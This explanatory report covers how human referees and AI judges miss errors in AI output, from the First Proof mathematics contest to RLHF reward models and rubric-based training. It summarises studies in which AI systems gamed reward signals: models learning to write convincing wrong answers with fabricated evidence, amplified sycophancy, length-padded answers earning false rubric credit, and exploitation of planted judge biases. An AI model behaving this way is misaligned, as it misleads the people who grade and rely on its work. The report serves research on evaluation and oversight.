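The referees accepted answers that differed from the reference solutions. For problem 3, nobody knows the full range of p for which the inequality holds. It fails, for example, at p = 0.4 with three equal weights, because the sum reaches 0.4 only if at least two of the three events happen, which has a probability of 0.352. The reference solution proved the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Solution 3A proved it for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees accepted this solution and thought that the result for p = 2/k was new.

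### Correct proofs that borrowed without credit

The organizers told the referees to give any correct and comprehensible solution a verdict of minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations. Some solutions passed only because of this rule.

Problem 2 is a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands, which are strips glued into a loop with a half twist. Richard Schwartz, who had solved the original question, contributed the variant. Solution 2A follows his published paper line by line in places. It reuses his terms, such as "T-patterns", and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cites the paper. Solution 2B also uses his arguments and labels, and its bibliography lists two older papers on the subject but not his. One referee, whose identity the editors say readers can deduce, called this omission "pretty shocking".

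Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected 2A immediately if a human had submitted it. Both solutions received minor revisions. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, called the lack of citations in the AI answers "egregious" (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

By contrast, 2D openly relied on Schwartz's theorem and failed, because the theorem does not apply to the maps in the new problem. This fits the scheme's main purpose, which was to measure whether AI systems can produce correct proofs. But the missing credit in 2A and 2B is an outweighed error by design, because the referees noticed it but under the rule it could not affect whether the solution passed.

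The referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in at least 11 of the 17 solutions that passed. In Solution 9A, some results described as "standard" come from recent papers, which appear in the bibliography with no indication of where they are used. The referees reported that this made the solution harder to verify.

Referees could not fail a correct proof for poor writing. They agreed that proof 7B was unfit for publication because it was far too long, contained misleading citations and never defined one of its main terms. Its arguments were correct, so they graded it "minor revisions".

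### Where referees differed

Of 1A's two referees, the one who reported the more serious fault gave the more lenient verdict. This referee called the solution essentially flawless, but reported that its overview of the strategy, which the proof did not depend on, was misleading at best and possibly false. The other referee recommended minor revisions because some sentences were hard to understand.

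The 8A solution presents a claim as a known fact and cites two sources for it, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on the claim and concluded that it was probably true, but that proving it would take substantial work. They agreed on this fault but debated whether to recommend major revisions or rejection, and the editors chose rejection.

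Neither disagreement affected whether the solution passed. However, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some answers were close to the pass line, so the totals are slightly uncertain.

These disputes are more like the Thai bar examiners' disagreement over a missing section than the disputes in the Open Proof Corpus, which mostly arose from overlooked errors. First Proof's referees may have had fewer disputes over missed errors because they could ask each other mathematical questions before writing their reports. That probably made the reports more accurate, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between people who have never spoken to each other.

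### Separate scores in the third round

In October, thirty reviewers refereed solutions to ten more problems, whose human proofs were up to 12 pages long. The main change was that the reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026).

Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Blank answers and admitted partial results scored zero, while wrong proofs could lose points. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting an answer raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. Anthropic's entry, Siege, withheld five of its ten answers and got three of the other five right. *From Solvers to Research* notes that this scoring accounts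 for the burden of reading a wrong proof.

ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's entry, solved seven. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four. Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. These results can't be pooled with those from June because the problems and the scoring had changed.

First Proof (2026) reports that four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. So at least three of GPT-6 Astra's correct solutions lacked adequate citations, as did at least two of ProofCouncil's. In June, such a solution would have passed. Separate scores let a reader see that a proof is correct but does not adequately credit its sources.

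*Continual Graph Memory* later tested its own system, Ansatz, on the same ten problems. A language model compared the results with the published answers, which the paper notes is not a review of the proofs. Such a comparison can miss errors like the one in Solution 5C, which reached the right answer by an invalid argument.

### Errors that no referee noticed

Like the physicians' verdicts in HealthBench, the referee reports can't reveal errors that everyone missed. The referees also had little time. Each of the 39 solutions had two or three referees, so the 30 referees had to complete between 78 and 117 reviews in two days, or about three or four each. According to Scientific American, refereeing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, although much of that time is probably waiting.

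Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding of the round was how difficult the solutions were to check. One referee judged 6B essentially flawless technically, but warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Any error the referees missed is more likely to be in a solution like this than in a short, clear one.

Specialists in the same field may all accept a familiar-sounding claim without looking it up, or trust a proof more because it follows the same outline as the author's solution.

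### Proof checkers as a test of referees

A researcher could look for these missed errors by translating the accepted proofs into a formal language such as Lean, whose proof checker isn't affected by confusing layout or persuasive tone.

Such a translation would expose the flaws in the rejected solutions. The theorem in 5C holds only for "almost every" starting point, so Lean would reject a step that applied a correct formal version of it to every starting point. In 4C, the translator would look for Guth's theorem and find nothing to translate. They could add the theorem as an unproved assumption, but Lean can list the assumptions behind a result, so a reader could see that it was assumed. In 8C, the translation would stop at the paragraph about standard arguments.

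The test can miss a referee's mistake if the translator repairs the proof along the way. For example, if a referee overlooked a false lemma and the translator replaces it with a true one, the finished version passes. A researcher would therefore have to log every departure from the written proof and classify each as a routine detail, a minor error or a serious one. To classify them, the researcher could use the referees' own question of whether someone would need to review the correction.

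A failed translation into Lean also leaves unclear whether the argument relies on a false claim or on a true one it didn't prove. The missing fact in 8A is probably true, but Lean would reject the argument either way. Someone would have to prove or disprove the fact to find out.

Formal checking of research proofs is already practical on a fairly large scale. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of them came with a complete Lean certificate. Within days of the release, 3 proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, about 5% of the total, counting only faults found by then. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

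### Whether the formal statement is the right one

At the time, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements of OpenAI's results matched the original problems. If a formal statement is easier than the intended one, its certificate is still valid, but the original problem may remain unsolved.

Several AI systems, writing in ordinary prose, proved an easier statement than the one they were given. Nelson's question in the first round requires a single function W that works for every object in a family. In some attempts, the system chose a different W for each object. That easier version is well known, and a formal proof of it would pass a proof checker. In the second round, 4B proved a weaker theorem than the one in the problem, and the referees rejected it.

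Unstated conventions cause the opposite difficulty. Weinberger's question is about lattices in semisimple groups. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) notes that mathematicians reading the question assume by convention that the groups are linear, although not all semisimple groups are. A word-for-word formalization would omit this assumption and require a proof of a broader claim than Weinberger intended.

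Some requirements are hard to formalize. Williams's question in the first round asks for a "nontrivial" random process with a particular long-run distribution. AI systems often answered with a general method that works for any distribution because it builds the desired formula into the process. Williams had ruled this out by requiring that the process not be described using certain polynomials. Some attempts replaced the polynomials with an equivalent formula, which a formal version of the rule might well have allowed. Problem 9 in the second round asks for a "combinatorial interpretation" of some numbers, and the referees had to judge how natural each proposed interpretation was.

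The Ramanujan Challenge, another test of AI-assisted proofs, used a language model to grade written proofs and code separately. The grading instructions, published in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), allow only partial credit for code that verifies just part of a proof. Checking whether the code states the intended theorem is usually much less work than refereeing the whole proof, but the checker must still know the field well enough to notice a missing condition.

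## How graders' misses enter a learned reward model

Developers also train language models on graders' choices, so a model can learn to make errors that graders miss. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which one they would choose. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that earn a high reward. The reward model scores many answers that nobody has graded, so the graders' mistakes can affect those scores too.

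### Fitting rewards to choices

A reward model gives every answer a number, its reward. The Bradley-Terry model, which Yang and colleagues used to rank legal work, connects these numbers to choices:

probability that graders prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

The gap is A's reward minus B's. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that A wins, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If graders prefer A in 65 of 100 comparisons, it maximizes 65 × ln(P) + 35 × ln(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that A wins. The maximum is at P = 0.65. Solving the first formula for the gap then gives

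gap = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = ln(0.65 ÷ 0.35) = 0.62

A real reward model has to fit many different pairs at once, so it only approximates these values.

### When the faulty answer earns the higher reward

Suppose a grader compares a sound answer with a faulty one. The grader catches the error 30% of the time and picks the sound answer, and guesses the rest of the time. The sound answer then wins 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.62 in log-odds. The reward model therefore still learns to score the sound answer higher, even though the grader misses most errors.

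Now suppose the faulty answer looks more complete, perhaps because it cites an invented study, and wins 80% of the time when the grader misses the error. The sound answer then wins only 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44% of the time, and the gap is ln(0.44 ÷ 0.56), or about −0.24. The grader still catches the error 30% of the time, but the reward model now favors the faulty answer.

More data helps in the first case but not in the second. If graders prefer the sound answer 44% of the time, a sample of 100 comparisons has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the sound answer could still win narrowly by chance. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin is about 1 point, and the reward model will almost certainly favor the error.

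In general, the faulty answer gets the higher reward if

(1 − catch rate) × (how often it wins when the grader misses the error) > 50%

If the flawed answer wins 80% of the comparisons in which graders miss its error, they have to catch more than 37.5% of the errors to prevent a reversal. If it always wins those comparisons, they have to catch more than half. The doctors in the MEDEC test caught about 66%, which would be enough in either case, but the physicians in the inbox simulation corrected only about a third, which would be too few in both. Both groups read single texts, though, and might catch a different share of errors when comparing two answers side by side.

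### Why the usual corrections for noise don't help

Developers can correct for random labeling mistakes if they know the error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. If a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, the method subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels and divides by 1 − 2ε. In the first example, 35% of the labels are wrong, so 1 − 2ε is 0.30, the same as the catch rate. At ε = 50%, the divisor is zero and the labels contain no information to learn from.

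This correction assumes the same error rate for every pair. In the second example, 56% of the labels are wrong for one kind of pair. If such pairs are a small part of a dataset in which 10% of all labels are wrong, a reward model corrected for the 10% average will still prefer the worse answer in those pairs.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Its software flagged 1.44% of the labels in one public preference dataset as possibly wrong and 47.77% in another. Nobody checked these flags by hand, so they are only a rough indication of how many labels are wrong.

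Recruiting graders who work independently wouldn't remove a shared tendency either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out the algebra for a hypothetical case where stressful working conditions change what graders prefer. They have no evidence yet that this happens, but the same algebra applies to any tendency. If 20% of the choices are 15 percentage points more likely to favor one kind of answer, the overall preference moves by 3 points, however many graders there are. Correlation between graders makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the average shift.

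### How training magnifies a small gap

A gap of −0.24 looks harmless, but training can turn it into a large change in behavior. Developers usually include a penalty, here called λ, for moving away from the starting model. Under ideal training, the odds of writing one answer rather than another are

new odds = old odds × e^(gap ÷ λ)

Suppose a model chooses between the two answers in the example and writes the faulty one 20% of the time before training. The table shows how often it would write the faulty one after training.

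| Penalty λ | Grader guesses after a miss | Grader is drawn to the faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 74% |

With the weaker penalty, training nearly eliminates the error in one case and makes it the usual answer in the other. Real training is less exact, but it should change the error rate in the same direction in each case.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this with a different attractive feature, agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they then sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sampling more replies increased agreement with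 the false belief on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

They also prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds across pairs determines which kind of answer gets the higher reward, even with unlimited data. Suppose faulty answers win 60% of the votes in nine pairs and 1% in a tenth. The faulty answers win most of the comparisons, but their average log-odds is about −0.09, so the sound answers get a slightly higher reward. A few errors that nearly every grader catches can therefore offset many that graders tend to miss, at least when the same prompt produces both.

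Reward models can also rely on attractive features more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon or vagueness, and asked three people to judge each pair. For both features, reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. One likely source is a slight imbalance in the training data. When only one answer in a pair had jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A preference for vagueness would be a particular problem in medicine, because leaving out a dose is one way to avoid stating a wrong one.

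Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% across all five features they studied by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version is labeled as worse. Developers could similarly add pairs in which a polished answer with a planted error is labeled as worse than a plainer, correct one.

A model doesn't always learn the errors in its training signal. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers to training problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still generalized to new problems when almost all the answers were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards but generalized poorly. The rewards came from the answer key, so the experiment doesn't test reward models, but it suggests that the damage depends on the model as well as the labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) concluded that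 the structure of a supervisor's mistakes matters as well as their number.

### Split verdicts reduced to one label

If three graders split two to one between two answers, a reward model trained on all three votes should learn a gap of ln 2, or 0.69, between the answers' rewards. Many developers keep only the majority's choice, which makes the pair indistinguishable in the training data from one on which all three graders agreed.

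Majority labels also widen the reward gap when it already favors the flawed answer. If the sound answer wins 44% of individual votes, it wins only 41% of three-person majorities, and the gap goes from −0.24 to −0.36.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which people disagreed about which answer was better in 39% and 24% of pairs. Standard reward models predicted about as strong a preference for these pairs as for undisputed ones. Training on every vote didn't solve the problem. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at telling disputed pairs from undisputed ones.

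Most of the disagreements examined were about taste, such as how much detail to give. Errors in an answer contributed to only 14% of them in one dataset and 24% in the other. The requests were general, though, so the share could be higher for expert work.

### Wrong answers that became harder to detect

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. One small language model answered questions about long stories, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Once the models were trained, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

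The table shows how often graders accepted a wrong answer. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison isn't affected by a change in difficulty.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | Reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
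| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the story task, the trained model supported wrong choices with better fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. In the programming task, it wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests the students tried. In one case, the students accepted a faulty program that passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, although they had easily found the fault in an earlier version that passed 58.3%.

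Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on two simple tests rather than human approval, because they had noticed that people usually check a program with a few such tests. The reward therefore did not cover errors that only a harder test would expose, much as a rubric does not cover a wrong dose that no criterion mentions.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the story results. They point out that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the story. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score whether an argument sounded plausible.

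Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so the full stories account for most of the improvement. They didn't repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the remaining wrong answers had become harder to detect. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where the original experiment's code had shortened about a third of the prompts.

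Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was realistic, because people with little time can't check a long text. That is a fair description of some grading, but the experiment shows only what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model has the facts, not what RLHF does in general. A reward model that scores a legal memo without access to the cited decisions similarly lacks the facts it needs.

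A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), supports the same conclusion. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test about products for sale, the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to mislead.

### Critics for answers already graded

OpenAI tried to reduce such errors by helping graders find them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique answers. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

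McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first grader had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases. In a separate test without critiques, a second grader gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

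The 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged, so it isn't the error rate of all "flawless" answers. The difference from 6% reflects both the critic's selection of suspicious answers and the help its criticisms gave reviewers in finding errors. Some reviewers may have accepted a false criticism, since the critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Still, a second reading without help would probably have left many of these errors in the training data.

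The study doesn't show that critics lead to better models, because training one model on the corrected grades and another on the originals would have cost too much. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. If they did, scattered human mistakes would give way to mistakes in the same direction, the kind that more data can't fix.

More recent work suggests that graders can rely too much on AI help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the facts in 1,918 sentences by Google's Gemini. An AI checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. Leaving the cases where it was least confident to people raised accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. As people gained practice,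 the quotations stopped helping.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. In one form of assistance, a model suggested up to three answers with reasons, and in another, it split the task into parts and filled in most of them. Neither changed people's overall accuracy much, but the accuracy of three-person panels fell from about 36% to 20–22% on questions the model got wrong by itself, and rose by 7 to 12 points on those it got right.

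With assistance, people corrected fewer of the model's errors, and a reward model trained on their judgments would inherit more of them. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this change. The comparison wasn't a controlled test of cause and effect, but showing graders the evidence for and against a claim, without a verdict, seems safer for now.

### From stories and code to expert work

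The arithmetic of reversed rewards applies to any subject, but the measured effects may not. None of these experiments trained a model on the preferences of doctors, lawyers or mathematicians. Wen and colleagues used small models and non-specialists, and did not test more capable evaluators.

Experts know more than the story readers did, but they don't necessarily spend more time grading. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically took less than the story readers' three minutes for each comparison, and the instructions for the law professors suggested even less time. Legal grading also resembles the story task because the text needed to judge an answer is often outside the answer itself. The same is true in medicine when graders assess summaries of long patient records.

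Mathematics is closer to programming, because formal checking can supply a reward that doesn't depend on how convincing a proof sounds. But a reversal is still possible where people or reward models judge written proofs.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) argues that much earlier research on assisted grading used tasks that were too easy, such as school arithmetic and questions about short stories. Recchia and colleagues compiled solutions with expert-labeled errors in medicine, mathematics, science and coding, but not law. On some of these tasks, experts were still better than the best models at finding errors. Recchia and colleagues also consider it an open question whether training on the individual steps of mathematical solutions helps models find errors in fields such as medicine and law, where reasoning is less orderly.

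To predict whether a reward model will score faulty answers above correct ones in any of these fields, researchers need to know how often experts miss an error and how often they then choose the answer that contains it. They could measure both by pairing a plain, correct answer with a polished one that contains a planted error, and asking experts to choose one and explain why. If doctors chose the polished answer more than half the time, a reward model that fitted their choices would score it higher too.

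## Experiments that trained models on rubric scores

Developers can also reward a language model directly for each rubric criterion that an LLM judge marks as met, without using a learned reward model. This training has raised scores on medical and science benchmarks. But three studies from 2026 found that a model's rubric score can keep rising after its answers have stopped improving.

### How a rubric score changes the model

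Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a typical training loop:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. An LLM judge, in this case GPT-4o-mini, checks each answer against the question's rubric.
3. A program divides the points earned by the points available. The result is the answer's reward.
4. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

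The size of the change in step 4 depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a group has four answers, with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the two middle answers differ only in that one gives a tenth of the correct dose, and no criterion covers the dose, training treats them the same. If the wrong dose is in the 0.9 answer, training makes the error more likely, along with everything else in that answer.

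Even a criterion that names the correct dose may not stop training from reinforcing a wrong one. One rubric that Gunjal and colleagues used, for a question about treating severe acidosis with sodium bicarbonate, requires a dose of about 150 mEq over the first four hours. Under their weights, an answer that said 15 mEq but met every other criterion would still earn 4.3 of 5.3 points, or 81%. If the other answers to the question averaged less than that, training would reinforce the answer with the wrong dose.

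### The case for rubric rewards

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using reference answers as a guide. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on scores from those rubrics. With their best method, the model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than when it was trained on a judge's overall rating without a rubric. It scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test.

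GPT-4o-mini provided the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% gain on HealthBench may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because that benchmark has an answer key.

In another experiment, they trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
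|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly worked better for training than an overall rating, and a model with a good reference answer could write them about as well as people did. But removing the criteria for common mistakes from the model-written rubrics left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble predicting which mistakes will matter.

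### Credits that stronger judges rejected

Rubric training can go wrong because the judge gives an answer credit for criteria it doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out important faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. In each field, it trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training. On answers from the model before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both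 fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They counted a credit as false if all three panel members rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that were false rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points when trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

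By the panel's grading, the model's medical answers rose from 25% of the available points to 38% by step 250, then slipped to 36% by step 450, while the scores from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% before training to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% at step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B had reached 31.6% on HealthBench by step 450.

Some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts. They measured agreement by averaging the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5, GPT-OSS-120B 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3. So when the panel overruled GPT-OSS-120B, it is unclear which the experts would have supported. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is stronger evidence, especially because HealthBench scores fell at about the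 same time.

### Which false credits grew

GPT-5.4 and a smaller model sorted all 53,447 false credits by the reason for the judge's mistake. The examples in this table are invented:

| Judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion | 36.0% | Recommends steroids and says when to seek help | Recommends steroids |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Gives the dose without a reason |
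| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | Recommends 150 mEq over four hours | Discusses bicarbonate dosing in general |

Training with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, produced about seven times as many false credits as training with GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

These are all overlooked errors, because a criterion covered the point and the judge failed to enforce it. Most are omissions, but a judge that matches loosely can also miss a false statement. If it only checks whether an answer discusses dosing, it will give 15 mEq and 150 mEq the same credit. Splitting bundled criteria, as Dixit and Hosseini recommend, should reduce the most common kind of error. Better wording alone may not be enough, because the grading instructions already told the judge to reject an answer that met only part of a criterion.

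The panel applied the same criteria as the training judge, so this count can't include errors that the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues had to look for those errors without the rubric.

### Longer answers that other judges liked less

A panel of three models compared the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained under GPT-OSS-120B. When panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer 85.8% of the time. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer 78.4% of the time.

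Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, help explain the reversal:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubric points rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 3.6% depended on whether its statements were true. A false claim therefore lowered the score only slightly even when a criterion covered it, which makes it an outweighed error. Many false claims were probably not covered by any criterion.

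As the model met more of the rubric criteria for including information, its answers contained more claims and more false claims, but the percentage of claims that were false did not rise. Most likely, the model made mistakes at about the same rate but wrote much longer answers. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has one error on average, and an answer with 60 has three.

The trained model met 39.1% of the criteria that required its statements to be correct, up from 36.2%, even though its rating for factual correctness fell. The judges may have noticed more errors when told to count them than when checking about 26 criteria.

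The instructions for judging without a rubric also favored the original model. Judges had to pay special attention to false claims and mark down an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong". They also rated conciseness and relevance separately, which drew further attention to length. A doctor who wanted a thorough answer might have chosen differently, so the 78.4% is not a neutral measure of quality.

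The decline was much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. This may be because the answers to these questions grew by only about 70%. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics contain more criteria about faults, but that can't explain these ratings, since neither the training nor the judges without a rubric used HealthBench's criteria.

### A judge with a known bias

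Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows an answer's true quality, so it is hard to tell which bias a model is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds a chosen bias into the reward. In its testbed, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, and a second adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The researchers record the two scores separately, so they can see when the model starts to exploit the bonus.

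They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases, each on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table shows the three on HealthBench:

| Rewarded feature | Step at which exploitation began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Warm closing remarks | 68 | 43.2 |
| Stock phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 44.4 |
| Praise for the answer itself | 460 | 36.1 |

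The model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without any bonus. All three biases removed much or all of that improvement, and the model rewarded for self-praise scored lower than it had before training.

The model found a bias sooner if the feature was already common in good answers. In the first 60 steps, warm closings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones (an odds ratio of 1.02), while self-praise was rarer in good answers (0.57). The instruction-following runs had the same pattern. Six runs are few, but a plausible explanation is that rewards for good answers also reinforce whatever features usually accompany them. A judge that favors specific studies or case citations might be easy to exploit for this reason.

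The model discovered the bias sooner when the bonus was larger. It began exploiting the bonus for stock phrases at step 133 when the bonus was 0.3 and at step 70 when it was 1.0. Real judges' biases are probably smaller and less consistent, so these step numbers don't predict how soon a commercial model would find them.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find the starting point from the training logs, without access to the separate scores. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors, which checked each sampled step separately, detected nothing in three of the six runs. However, the planted features were mostly visible in the wording, and an agent that can detect a repeated closing phrase may still miss a decline in the accuracy of drug doses.

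Two authors checked the rubric judge by scoring outputs from 24 training steps themselves. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. Since they used the same rubrics, this check would not have exposed errors the rubrics didn't cover.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same habits at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent models from relying on such habits by leaving a new random part of the criteria out of the reward at each step. They scored all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so that no answer could win only because its criteria were easier.

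They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks, using the full rubrics. The table gives its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria hidden | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
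| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Hiding criteria mainly slowed the later decline. In science, the model trained on full rubrics had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 16.4 points for the model trained with half the criteria hidden. Late in training, every science answer from the full-rubric model ran to the length limit.

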